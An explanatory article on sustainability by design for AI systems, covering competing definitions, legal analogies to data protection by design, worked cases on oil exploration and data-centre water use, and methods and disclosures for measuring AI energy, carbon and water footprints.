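# Sustainability by design for AI systems: principles, practice and evidence

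## What does it mean for an AI system to be sustainable by design?

Sustainability by design is the principle of treating a technical system's sustainability as a requirement from the start of planning, alongside performance and cost. For an AI system, this means considering electricity, water, materials and emissions when choosing the model, chips and location. Once the system is running, those choices are hard to reverse, and nobody can recover the resources already used. Engineers, lawyers and environmental researchers all use the phrase, but they disagree about how much it requires. For some, it means doing the same computation with less electricity. Others want the team to ask whether anyone needs the computation at all, and still others want it to consider working conditions and the concentration of economic power.

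Part of the disagreement arises because "sustainability" has more than one definition. The World Commission on Environment and Development, a United Nations body, defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without leaving later generations unable to meet theirs. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) traces a second definition to the environmental economist Edward Barbier, who proposed in 1987 that sustainable development has environmental, societal and economic pillars and requires all three together. The paper observes that in writing about AI, "sustainability" usually refers only to the environment.

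### What an AI system consumes

Most current AI systems learn from data. They are trained and run in data centres on specialised chips, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs). Google also builds its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Researchers divide the life of an AI system into hardware manufacture, training (the computation that produces a model), inference (the computation each time somebody uses the model) and disposal. Life-cycle assessment adds up the environmental effects of all these stages, from raw materials to waste, for a defined unit of service such as one training run or a thousand answers.

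The environmental impact of an AI system begins with the materials in its hardware. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment for the German Informatics Society, puts the weight of a standard server at about 15.8 kg, of which 12.27 kg is iron and its alloys. The server contains only 1.2 g of gold and 60 g of tin, but weight is a poor guide to environmental damage. Small-scale gold mining worldwide, for all purposes, releases over 1,000 tonnes of mercury a year, and tin mining has harmed soil, seabed and coral reefs in the Indonesian province of Bangka Belitung. Chip manufacturing also uses many chemicals: the first phase of processing a silicon wafer takes more than 1,000 steps and about 300 chemicals. Google's study of its TPUs put emissions from manufacture and transport at 208 to 585 kg of CO2 equivalent per chip (a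 unit that converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect). Embodied emissions per chip rose 1.8-fold between a 2020 generation and a 2024 one, mostly because newer chips need more memory. Schön and colleagues add that the study leaves out water and chemical waste, and that no GPU maker has produced an equivalent study.

Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of hardware. Operational emissions come from the electricity that runs it, and depend on how much the system uses and on the carbon intensity of the supply, which is the greenhouse gas released in generating one kilowatt-hour (kWh). *Information is Physical* (Şimşek, 2026) reports that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), took about 433,000 kWh and emitted 24.7 tonnes, which works out at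 57 grams per kWh. On a grid at 400 grams, the same run would have emitted about 173 tonnes. GPT-3, an OpenAI model of nearly the same size, emitted about 502 tonnes, and BLOOM's cleaner electricity accounts for most of the difference. Hardware manufacture added 11.2 tonnes for BLOOM, 22% of all its development emissions by the figures in Schön and colleagues. The French company Mistral AI put the hardware share for its model Large 2 at 11%. This share grows as electricity gets cleaner, so a team that already uses low-carbon power has to look at its chips next.

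Data centres use some of their electricity for cooling and lose some in power conversion. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a site uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. A site that draws 12 megawatts to supply 10 megawatts of computing has a PUE of 1.2. PUE does not account for how the electricity is generated, so a site with a perfect PUE of 1.0 may still run on coal.

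AI systems use water at several stages. Chip factories rinse wafers with it, many power stations need it to generate electricity, and many data centres evaporate it to cool their servers. Withdrawal is the water a site takes in, and consumption is the part it does not return. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC withdrew an estimated 105 billion litres in 2022 and discharged 71 billion as wastewater, so it consumed about a third. Şimşek cites an estimate by Pengfei Li and colleagues that training GPT-3 used 5.4 million litres, including electricity generation and server manufacture. Some 700,000 litres of that, about an eighth, evaporated on site, so measuring water only at the data centre would have missed most of the total.

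After a model is trained, inference continues for as long as people use it. Each answer uses few resources, but models give billions of answers a day, and for widely used systems inference can become the largest operational burden. Li and colleagues estimate that 10 to 50 medium-length exchanges with a GPT-3-class model consume half a litre of water. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reported that data centres' electricity demand rose 17% that year, against 3% for electricity demand as a whole, even though the electricity used per AI task was falling fast. Operators also eventually replace the hardware, which requires more mining. *Assessing the Sustainability of AI* (2022), by the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, warns that careless disposal of old hardware can release harmful chemicals.

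### From product design to data protection to AI

The phrase "by design" reached AI from other fields. In 2008 John Ehrenfeld published *Sustainability by Design*, on consumer culture, and Carlo Vezzoli and Ezio Manzini published *Design for Environmental Sustainability*, on products. The reasoning behind such work is that a designer decides which materials go into an object, whether anyone can repair it and how much power it draws, and a customer can change little of that later.

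European law made a similar idea a legal duty in Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* of the European Parliament and Council (2016), which covers "data protection by design and by default". The article obliges a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to put safeguards in place both when it chooses the means of processing and during the processing itself. It gives the example of pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, as a safeguard that can serve principles such as data minimisation, the rule that an organisation collects no more data than its purpose requires. The duty is qualified, since a controller may take into account the state of the art, the cost, the purposes of the processing, and how likely and severe the risks are. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*,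 expected flaws in the article to hinder its influence on how people develop information systems. Anyone who applies the same model to another field also takes on that weakness.

In *Sustainable AI Regulation* (2023 preprint, published in a journal in 2024), Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, applies the idea of data protection by design to AI's effect on the climate. Older data protection law relied on individuals to assert their rights and on authorities to open inquiries, remedies that he writes "often come too late and are exercised too rarely". Article 25 of the GDPR therefore shifted the effort from control after the fact to the design stage. Hacker wants the same shift for climate, with developers taking every reasonable measure to reduce digital technology's contribution to warming. He also argues that rights are worth little to people who lack the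 material means to exercise them, so if climate change destroys those means, data protection becomes a luxury for a few rich jurisdictions.

The objections that enforcement comes "too late" and "too rarely" arguably apply more to emissions than to privacy. An unlawful database can at least be deleted, but the gas from a training run is in the atmosphere before a regulator has seen the model. People whose data leaks also have a reason to complain, whereas no one in particular is harmed by a given tonne of CO2. Hacker adds that other companies build applications on top of large models, so a developer's wasteful choice passes down to all of them. He also observes that a system's footprint is unrelated to its danger to health or rights, the criterion the EU's AI Act uses to classify systems. He would therefore bind developers of low-risk systems too, and have them compare their options in a sustainability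 impact assessment during modelling.

The analogy with data protection by design is imperfect because a controller can often meet the ideal of not collecting a piece of data at all, whereas running a model always uses some electricity. Sustainability by design therefore needs a standard for how much is acceptable, and "reasonable" is too vague to be one.

### Neighbouring ideas

Most later writing relies on a distinction that the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe drew in *Sustainable AI* (2021), which divides the field into two branches. AI for sustainability is the use of AI to reach environmental or social goals, such as bringing affordable clean energy to more people. The sustainability of AI concerns the harm caused by building and running the systems themselves. She holds that nobody can achieve the first while ignoring the second. She asked whether results like those of AlphaGo Zero, a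 Google program that taught itself the board game Go, are worth the 96 tonnes of CO2 generated over 40 days of training. Sustainability by design belongs mainly to the sustainability of AI, since it governs how people build systems.

That leaves out the effects of how AI is used. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, point to applications that do environmental harm, such as AI in fossil fuel extraction or in advertising that raises consumption. First-order effects, in their scheme, come from the system's own life cycle, second-order effects from what the application changes, for better or worse, and third-order effects from slower shifts in prices, habits and economic structure. A designer who looks only at the sustainability of AI therefore considers only first-order effects.

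Green AI is a narrower and older term. Roy Schwartz and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for research that reaches new results "while taking into account the computational cost". In *Green AI*, Rojahn and Grum (2025) reviewed 103 studies and found that many later papers cite this definition without adding criteria. Rojahn and Grum use Green AI only for the measurable ecological performance of AI systems, and place fairness, accessibility and labour rights under the broader term Sustainable AI. Their definition of Green AI includes water and materials, but it also counts faster work and lower production costs among its "positive environmental impacts", which makes the distinction between the two terms less clear.

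Green AI gives a team a measure of quality, and sustainability by design requires the team to apply that measure while designing the system and to act on the result. A researcher who compresses a finished model to reduce its power use is doing good Green AI, but the model is not sustainable by design, because nobody considered its power use when designing it.

### Efficiency: the same service with fewer resources

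On the narrowest reading, sustainability by design means that a team takes the service as given and looks for the way to provide it that uses the fewest resources. Under Hacker's working rule, for example, a developer must choose the more sustainable of two types of model that perform similarly. His comparisons include choosing between linear regression (a simple statistical formula) and deep learning, and between reusing an existing model and training a new one from scratch.

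The great strength of Hacker's rule is that people can check it. Two engineers who disagree about whether the world needs another chatbot can still agree on which of two chatbots uses less electricity, provided they fix the unit of comparison. Rojahn and Grum suggest using a training run, a single inference, or a task at a stated accuracy and speed. But the rule depends on what it means for models to "perform similarly", so it gives no clear answer when one model is slightly more accurate and uses fifty times the electricity.

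Total consumption is consumption per use multiplied by the number of uses. If a team halves the energy per answer while the number of answers triples, the total rises by half. The IEA's figures for 2025 show the same pattern, with consumption per task falling and overall consumption rising. A design standard that covers only the single task does not address total consumption, whether or not the efficiency gains cause some of the growth.

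### Sufficiency: whether anyone needs the service

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, ranks sufficiency first among its remedies, then efficiency, then renewables. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) applies that order to AI. Before choosing a tool, the user asks "Do I need it?" and whether the benefits outweigh the environmental, economic and social drawbacks. A team that begins with efficiency has already assumed that the task is worth doing.

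Writers on sufficiency mean at least two different things by it. *Sustainable AI Assistance Through Digital Sobriety* (2026), which concerns AI help with software work, calls a query unnecessary if a person could answer it adequately without AI, for example through an ordinary web search, or if it requests content that already exists. The definition assumes that the alternative uses fewer resources. This is an efficiency test that includes non-AI tools among the options. As the electricity used per AI answer falls, some queries will therefore stop counting as unnecessary, although the user's need has not changed.

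*Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) takes the more demanding view that sustainability depends on the absolute burden of the whole system and on whether society is willing to define how much computation is enough. Its measures include storage caps, slower synchronisation, scheduled downtime and low-computation modes in the interface. In *Environmental Slow AI*, Utz (2026) addresses the same subject from the perspective of design and the humanities, with five principles: restraint, sufficiency, selectivity over retention, material visibility and friction as affordance. The last is the least familiar. Utz argues that smooth defaults have taken decisions away from users without their noticing, and that a little deliberate friction lets users make them again.

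An obvious objection is that need can't be measured directly. The same use may be idle entertainment for one person and a consolation for another, so somebody has to decide what counts as a need. That could be the user at the moment of asking, the designer through defaults, or the state by law. Hacker himself considers the last option, with energy allowances that vary by social usefulness, and concedes that any such classification will be contentious. Proponents can fairly reply that companies already make these choices when they decide what to build and what to switch on by default, without calling them choices about need.

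### The broad reading: social and economic criteria as well

*Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI* (Rohde, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed version of the broad reading. It sets out 19 criteria with 67 indicators, based on a review of 112 academic publications and eight existing assessment schemes. An earlier version, which AlgorithmWatch described in 2022, had 13 criteria under the three classic pillars of sustainability. The 2023 version adds six on how an organisation governs its AI work.

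| Dimension | Criteria | Some of the indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (11 indicators) | Defined responsibilities; code of conduct; stakeholder participation; documentation; risk management; complaint mechanism | Contact persons for ethical matters; a way to report unfair decisions |
| Social (23) | Transparency and accountability; non-discrimination and fairness; technical reliability and human supervision; self-determination and data protection; inclusive and participatory design; cultural sensitivity | Methods to measure bias; users' control over their data; no addictive design |
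| Ecological (22) | Energy consumption; CO2 and greenhouse gas emissions; sustainability potential in application; embodied and shared resource use of hardware | Preference for less complex models; CO2 footprint; hardware recycling rate |
| Economic (11) | Market diversity and innovation potential; distribution effects in target markets; working conditions and jobs | Access to code and data; support for small firms and NGOs; fair wages along the life cycle |

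Two thirds of the indicators do not directly concern the environment. This is deliberate, because in Rohde and colleagues' view an AI industry with a small carbon footprint but a handful of dominant firms would not be sustainable. As an example of how these goals can conflict, they note that moving computation from a company's own servers to a large cloud provider often saves energy but also further concentrates the cloud market. They acknowledge that the indicators do not settle such trade-offs and call for social negotiation over them, though they regard some as irresolvable.

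Rojahn and Grum argue that Green AI should remain an ecological concept, because a broader one would make it unclear what a measurement shows. Hacker accepts that sustainability has three aspects but covers only the environmental one because of the urgency of the climate crisis. A broad definition also creates a practical problem because it covers so much. Rohde and colleagues turned the part that organisations can control into a self-assessment of up to 66 questions, with the answers grouped under ten headings. The separate headings keep good paperwork from hiding a poor energy record, but the organisation still has to decide which ones matter more. Rohde and colleagues tried the questionnaire with four organisations that develop AI and agreed not to publish the data, so the only support for the benefits they describe is their own account and invented examples.

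### Widening the boundary to the building

Hacker places the duty mainly on developers choosing between models. In a 2026 working paper, Şimşek applies sustainability by design more broadly, as a regulatory principle for AI infrastructure under which environmental effects count "from the outset" across hardware, software and operation, starting with the choice of site. Under this principle, planning authorities should favor places with low-carbon electricity and a use for waste heat, such as a district heating network. Servers and accelerators should be durable, modular and easy to repair and take apart. In software, efficiency should rank beside accuracy, so that developers avoid heavy models where lighter ones would do. Şimşek borrows the idea of a "Sustainability Alignment Tax", some loss of performance, convenience or profit that developers and regulators should willingly accept. Operators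 should use verifiable renewable power, ideally from new capacity, and recover their heat.

The software part of Şimşek's account is close to the efficiency reading, except that Şimşek would let a team give up some performance, whereas Hacker's rule applies only when performance is about equal. Şimşek adds an outright limit, an internationally coordinated restriction on using drinking water for cooling in regions short of water. Şimşek does not think design requirements are enough, because they remain largely procedural and growth in use can outweigh their effect. Şimşek therefore also asks whether each major application is worth the harm it does to the planet.

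### Three cases

In a first example, an oil company uses a small, carefully compressed model, run on renewable power, to find new deposits. The system does very well if sustainability means efficiency. It also meets Şimşek's design requirements, which concern the infrastructure and leave aside the separate question of worth. It passes the digital sobriety test too, because no tool that uses fewer resources gives comparable help. Sufficiency counts against it only if someone asks how much oil is enough. Rohde and colleagues mention faster oil and gas exploration as a use that conflicts with environmental goals. Their criterion on sustainability potential in application would give the system a low score, but a low score on that criterion does not rule a system out.

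Kunkel and colleagues cite an industry estimate that AI and digital tools can lower the upstream costs of oil and gas, those of exploration and production, by 10 to 20%. Cheaper extraction can do harm by lowering prices, which raises demand for the fuel and delays its replacement. A model that finds the same oil with fewer wells would lower the harm per barrel, but this is a defence only if output stays the same, and oil companies do not usually pay for exploration to keep output the same. Even a modest increase in production would cause far more emissions than the electricity that runs the model.

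By contrast, a power-hungry model can save more energy than it uses. In an invented example, a large model uses 1 gigawatt-hour a year and saves 5 by controlling the heating of a city's offices, while a smaller one uses 0.1 and saves 3. The smaller model uses a tenth of the energy, but the large one has the higher net saving, at 4 gigawatt-hours against 2.9. If the smaller model could save 4.5, it would be better on both measures. Hacker's rule handles this case well enough if "performance" means energy saved, but badly if it means the accuracy of a temperature forecast.

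AlgorithmWatch comes close to defining sustainability by net balance, describing a system that consumes more resources than its use saves as the opposite of environmentally sustainable. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every system built for another purpose, including tools for medical diagnosis. The test seems right for systems justified only by the energy they save, but the baseline for measuring that saving is hard to choose. Rojahn and Grum accept a non-AI method as a comparator, and they count benefits outside the AI system only when someone has quantified them within the same declared boundaries. In offices where AI adjusts the heating to occupancy, for example, a cheap timer might capture most of the saving. Someone who starts from sufficiency would ask why half-empty floors need heating, and an assessor using the broad criteria would also ask what the occupancy sensors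 record about the staff.

The net-balance argument is also weaker when applied to AI in general than to a particular system. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, a 2026 report on the IEA's findings, says that the energy sector still struggles to adopt AI tools for efficiency, while electricity demand from AI-focused data centres rose 50% in a single year. A heating model can be credited with the savings it actually makes, but savings that AI might someday make elsewhere are a poor reason to excuse a video generator.

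In the last case, the conflict is within the environmental pillar. A company builds a solar-powered data centre in a sunny, dry region, which keeps carbon emissions low but strains the water supply. Hacker saw this problem in proposals to "follow the sun", because the places with the best solar power tend to be hot, and hot places need more water for cooling. Şimşek reports that three planned Amazon data centres in Aragón, in northern Spain, are licensed to use an estimated 755,720 cubic metres of water a year, enough to irrigate about 233 hectares of corn. In March 2025 the regional government asked the EU for help with drought, and a local group named Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("Your cloud is drying my river") has called for a halt to new sites.

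The volume, about 2 million litres a day, is not remarkable in itself; Schön and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 38 million for a single large chip factory. More important is who else depends on the river, which a ratio such as litres per kilowatt-hour leaves out. An efficiency standard cannot rank this site against a coal-powered one in a rainy region without a way to weigh grams of CO2 against litres of scarce water. Sufficiency avoids this dilemma, since less computation means less of both, but it gives no guidance on where to put the computation that remains. Even the broad reading does little better. Rohde and colleagues list water as a data-centre efficiency metric but include no indicator for local scarcity, so the effects on farmers in Aragón would have to be considered under the criterion on stakeholder participation.

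Two of the 2026 proposals address water scarcity directly. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (Farid, Towkee and Nasreen, 2026) combines water metering with an algorithm that routes AI workloads according to regional water stress. Şimşek's restriction on drinking water would rule out the worst version of the site. The siting advice in Şimşek's paper is not entirely consistent, however. Reusing waste heat in homes requires a site near them, while the paper's impact assessment favours distance from residents because power generation and backup generators pollute the air. A developer who rents computing capacity can choose only among the regions that the cloud provider has already built.

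## How is the footprint of an AI system measured?

Most published footprints come from a short calculation. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, review the usual method, which starts from electricity and then converts it to emissions:

Energy (kWh) = hardware power (kW) × running time (h) × PUE

Operational emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity

To include manufacturing, analysts add a share of the hardware's embodied emissions. They usually calculate this share by dividing a machine's embodied emissions by the hours it will run over its life, then multiplying by the hours the AI system used it.

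The arithmetic is easy, but deciding which machines, hours and electricity to count is difficult, and two careful analysts can reach very different answers for the same model.

### BLOOM as a worked example

BLOOM, the open language model from 2022, is still the most useful example because *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) sets out every step of its estimate. The model trained for 118 days on 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, for a total of 1,082,990 GPU-hours. Luccioni and colleagues could not log the power draw throughout, so they used the chip's rated maximum of 400 watts because the GPUs ran at close to full load. This gives 433,000 kWh, and therefore 24.7 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, the figures usually quoted for BLOOM.

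That figure covers only the GPUs' electricity. To include more of the footprint, Luccioni and colleagues measured the cluster's power use in different states. During training it drew 200 kW, of which 109 kW went to computation, 64 kW to keeping the servers switched on, and 27 kW to networking, cooling and maintenance. From these measurements they calculated 256,646 kWh of idle consumption, which added 14.6 tonnes. They added another 11.2 tonnes for making the hardware, assuming 2,500 kg per server, 150 kg per GPU and a six-year life at 85% use. The total of 50.5 tonnes excludes disposal and the manufacture of network switches and cooling equipment.

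The operational part of that total is probably somewhat high. A cluster drawing 200 kW for 118 days uses about 567,000 kWh, which would produce 32 tonnes of emissions, but the two operational parts add up to 39.3 tonnes. The most likely explanation is that a GPU's rated maximum already includes its idle power, so the sum counts some of that power twice.

BLOOM's developers first trained several smaller models to settle the design, and together these emitted 35.8 tonnes, more than the final run.

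| What the figure for BLOOM includes | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|
| GPU electricity, final training run | 24.7 |
| The same, multiplied by a PUE of 1.2 | 30 |
| GPU electricity, idle consumption and hardware manufacture, final run | 50.5 |
| GPU electricity for all the project's experiments | 66.3 |
| All experiments, with idle consumption and hardware manufacture | 123.8 |

All five figures are defensible, and a headline that says "BLOOM emitted 25 tonnes" or "BLOOM emitted 124 tonnes" may be accurate either way.

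The grid's carbon intensity affects the result at least as much as the choice of boundary. At 400 grams of CO2e per kWh, the 50.5 tonnes would have been about 287 tonnes, and manufacturing's share would have fallen from 22% to 4%.

The choice of grid can change which of two models has the larger footprint. *LLaMA* (2023), a paper on Meta's language models, estimates that training emitted 27 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for BLOOM and 82 tonnes for OPT, a Meta model of nearly the same size, based on the grid where each was trained. When the paper applies the US average of 385 grams per kWh to both, the estimates become roughly 180 tonnes for BLOOM and 140 for OPT. BLOOM's is now higher because it used more electricity. The first comparison is the right one for actual emissions, while the second is better for judging the engineering.

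### Per run, per request or per token

Users of a finished model learn little from the total for its training run. For inference, analysts usually divide the emissions over some period by the number of requests in it, so the result depends on how busy the machines were. Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM as a live service for about 18 days on 16 GPUs, and it used 914 kWh to answer 230,768 requests, or about 4 watt-hours (Wh) each. Roughly three quarters of that electricity was used to keep the model loaded in memory, even when there were no requests. If the service had received twice as many requests, with no other change, it would have used about 2.5 Wh per request.

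A narrower unit is the token, the word fragment that a language model reads and writes. Energy per token makes it easier to compare models doing different amounts of work, but it doesn't reflect how many tokens each model needs for an answer. If one model uses half the energy per token of another but writes three times as many tokens, its answer uses 50% more energy. Token counts vary even more between requests than between models. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, estimated in September 2026 that a typical session with an AI agent, which works through many steps by itself, uses 27 times the energy of a typical chat session with the same model. A figure for energy per request therefore means very little unless the analyst says what kind of request it covers.

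Kim and colleagues suggest spreading a model's training emissions over all the requests it will ever answer. Mistral AI reports 20,400 tonnes for Large 2 and 1.14 grams for each further reply. That total would add 20 grams to each reply if spread over a billion replies, but only 0.2 grams if spread over 100 billion. A design team would want the per-reply figure at launch, but nobody knows then how many replies the model will give.

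### Meters, trackers and benchmarks

The most reliable way to measure electricity use is with a physical meter, on the power line or in the server rack. Kim and colleagues note that a meter on the whole building captures everything but cannot tell one program's consumption from another's, while sensors inside the chips can separate the components but miss some of the load. Electricity use can also be estimated from specifications, such as the type of chip and the training time. This requires no access to the machine but gives only a rough magnitude.

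CodeCarbon, the best-known software tracker, reads the hardware's power use while the code runs and multiplies the electricity used by the carbon intensity of the local grid. In the BLOOM service test, it attributed 75% of the electricity to GPUs, 23% to memory and 2% to CPUs. Only people who control the machine can use it, which rules out companies that buy answers from someone else's model. It also covers only the computer it runs on, leaving out cooling, spare machines elsewhere and manufacturing. Rojahn and Grum argue that results from such estimators should be calibrated against direct meters before anyone reports them. They also found that cloud providers' own emissions dashboards often omit water and supply-chain emissions.

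A benchmark removes some of the variation by fixing the task and the hardware. The AI Energy Score runs open models on Nvidia H100 GPUs one request at a time, measures mainly the GPUs' energy and awards a star rating. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, object that commercial services process many requests together, which uses the chips better and lowers the energy per request. The ML.ENERGY benchmark imitates those conditions more closely. Elsworth and colleagues found that two measurement approaches differed by a factor of six for the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, at about 580 prompts per kWh on one and 3,600 on the other. This difference matters for working out a company's emissions, but may not matter much for ranking models if the order stays the same.

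Outsiders cannot run closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini on their own hardware to measure their energy use. According to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company had published a comparison of its own models' energy use by late September 2026. That month the Sustainable AI Group released CLEER, a method for estimating models' energy use. The group ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models under realistic conditions, matched each closed model to the open ones that behave most like it, and calibrated the results against the few figures companies have disclosed. Google runs Gemini on its own TPUs, which the group could not measure, so the group's Gemini estimates start from Google's published energy figure for those chips and are not an independent check on Google.

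### Specifications and standards

The Green Software Foundation, an industry body, publishes the Software Carbon Intensity specification (SCI), which sets out how to convert electricity readings into a measure of carbon emissions. Its formula is (E × I + M) ÷ R, where E is energy, I is the carbon intensity of the electricity, M is the software's share of embodied emissions, and R is a unit such as one user or one request. The result is a rate, so it does not show a service's total emissions. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hugging Carbon* that the general specification also has a gap for AI, because it makes no use of a model's architecture or training data.

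The foundation has since written a version for AI, which the Swedish provider Berget AI has used. Its *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) gives figures for one typical request to the open model Kimi K3, with 5,000 input tokens and 387 output tokens. The request uses about 4 Wh wherever it runs. It emits 0.38 grams in Sweden, 89% of it from making the hardware, and 3.2 grams in Texas, 90% of it from electricity.

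Berget AI published its assumptions, so readers can see how much they affect the result. It assumes about 1,000 kg of embodied emissions for each GPU. The BLOOM study's assumptions give about 460 kg per GPU, including an eighth of the server's emissions, though for an older chip. Germany and Texas have almost the same carbon intensity in Berget AI's data, yet the request emits 2.5 grams in Germany and 3.2 grams in Texas, presumably because the company allows for more cooling in hot places. Berget AI also corrected its grid figures on the day of release, which cut the gap between Texas and Sweden from tenfold to 8.5-fold.

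Berget AI uses the average carbon intensity of each grid, but an extra data centre can cause grid operators to run a power station that would otherwise stand idle. The company concedes that estimates based on this marginal effect could significantly change the Swedish figure. Berget AI sells computing in Sweden, so the concession runs against its commercial interest.

Formal standards remain more general. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner the IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 20226:2025, on the environmental sustainability of AI systems. It covers indicators for the whole life cycle, including computing load, resource use, carbon, pollution and disposal. Paz-Ruza, Gama and colleagues (2025) argue in *A robust methodology for long-term sustainability evaluation of Machine Learning models* that the report suits assessing organisations and services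 but gives no procedure for testing a particular model. They regard Spain's UNE 0086:2025 as the first attempt at a certifiable standard for AI's environmental impact, covering operational energy, carbon conversion and embodied emissions. But it requires figures such as emissions per "epoch", one pass through the training data, which make no sense for many simpler models. Its official calculator is largely a wrapper around CodeCarbon.

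### What companies have disclosed

Elsworth and colleagues at Google had access that outsiders lack, so they could take readings from the power supplies of the machines that serve the Gemini assistant. They did this over periods of a day or more and divided the energy by the number of prompts. For May 2025 they reported 0.24 Wh, 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent and 0.26 millilitres of water for the median text prompt. The AI chips account for 0.14 Wh, the host computers' processors and memory for 0.06, and idle spare machines and data-centre overhead for 0.02 each. When they counted only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, which is roughly what a typical benchmark covers, the figure fell to 0.10 Wh.

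Google's published figures are smaller or narrower than they might seem, partly because they describe the median prompt. Some prompts use far more energy than others, and Elsworth and colleagues chose the median so that these would not distort the figure for ordinary use. That is reasonable for a user who wants to know about a typical question, but multiplying the median of 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts does not give Gemini's total consumption. The study also leaves out training, outside networks and users' devices.

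The choice of electricity accounting matters more for carbon. Google used market-based accounting, which credits a company for the clean energy it buys. This method put the emissions from its electricity at 94 grams per kWh in 2024. Location-based accounting, which uses the actual mix of the grids where the data centres are located, put them at 345 grams. Using the location-based figure in the study's formula raises the prompt's emissions from 0.03 to about 0.09 grams.

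The water figure covers only cooling at the data centre. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports that researchers think the real figure is far higher once it includes the water power plants use.

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) summarises a life-cycle assessment of its Large 2 model. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the study with support from the French environment agency ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed it. The assessment calculates electricity emissions with the location-based method and includes the manufacture of servers. Generating a 400-token reply with the company's assistant emits 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent and consumes 45 millilitres of water. The total for the model was 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 281,000 cubic metres of water, and 660 kg of antimony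 equivalent, a unit that weights mineral use by scarcity.

Mistral AI's assessment covers more than Google's but is vaguer in places. Mistral AI calls the 20,400 tonnes the footprint of training but also describes it as the impact "after 18 months of usage", so it is unclear how much comes from inference. The assessment gives no energy figure. Mistral AI and Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) both acknowledge that data on GPU manufacture are poor, although manufacturing makes up a significant share of the total.

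| | Elsworth and colleagues (Google) | Mistral AI | Berget AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median Gemini text prompt | 400-token reply | Request with 5,000 tokens in, 387 out |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not given | About 4 Wh |
| Emissions | 0.03 g | 1.14 g | 0.38 g (Sweden), 3.2 g (Texas) |
| Water | 0.26 mL, cooling only | 45 mL, life cycle | About 6 mL (Texas), cooling only |
| Electricity accounting | Market-based | Location-based | Location-based |
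| Hardware manufacture | Included for carbon | Included | Included for carbon |
| Training | Excluded | Reported in a separate total | Excluded |

Mistral AI's reply appears to emit nearly 40 times as much as Google's prompt. Calculating Google's electricity emissions on a location basis reduces the gap to about 12 times. The rest could come from longer answers, a larger model, a dirtier grid, less busy machines or a wider count of upstream emissions. Nobody outside the companies can work out how much each factor contributes, because Elsworth and colleagues do not give the length of the median answer and Mistral AI does not give its electricity use. These figures therefore do not show that Gemini is 12 or 40 times cleaner.

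OpenAI's figure comes from a single sentence by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues note that he gave no method or boundary. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh is also a median, not an average, so little can be concluded from the apparent agreement between the two.

Third-party estimates add their own assumptions. By default, the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes that a data centre runs on its own gas generators at 640 grams per kWh, with a PUE of 1.45. For the same electricity use at the chip, these defaults give about nine times the operational emissions that Google's values give. Users can change both settings, so anyone quoting a result should state the settings they used.

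The same problem occurs in accounts for whole companies. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026), Google's chief sustainability officer, Brandt, announced that the company had cut its operational emissions by 2% in 2025. Axios' article on the same report, *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), led with record greenhouse gas emissions, electricity use and water use. Both statements can be true because operational emissions exclude supply chain emissions, such as those from making chips and building data centres.

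### How good are estimates when developers disclose nothing?

Few developers publish any footprint, so most figures for AI as a whole are estimates. Wang and colleagues tested how reliable such estimates are, using models on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models. They first estimated the number of arithmetic operations in training, which for language models is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They then multiplied this by the energy the chips use per operation, by the PUE, by an allowance for restarts and delays, and by the carbon intensity of the region's electricity. Where a developer gave only part of this information, they filled the gaps with data from similar models.

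For 292 models whose developers had published training emissions, about 74% of the estimates fell within a factor of two of the published value and 82% within a factor of three. The median error was 32%. The estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was 8,176 tonnes, compared with a published 8,930. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, it was 1,010 tonnes, compared with 1,900.

Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of cases with the largest errors and the 5% with the smallest before calculating these rates. Putting them back would lower the 74% to about 72%. They had also first excluded disclosures they judged unreliable, which is a more serious limit. The published values are an unreliable standard too, because developers draw their boundaries differently. For BLOOM, Wang and colleagues count an estimate of 25 tonnes as a success because they compare it with 24.7, the available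 figure with the narrowest boundary. The test also covers only the training of open models.

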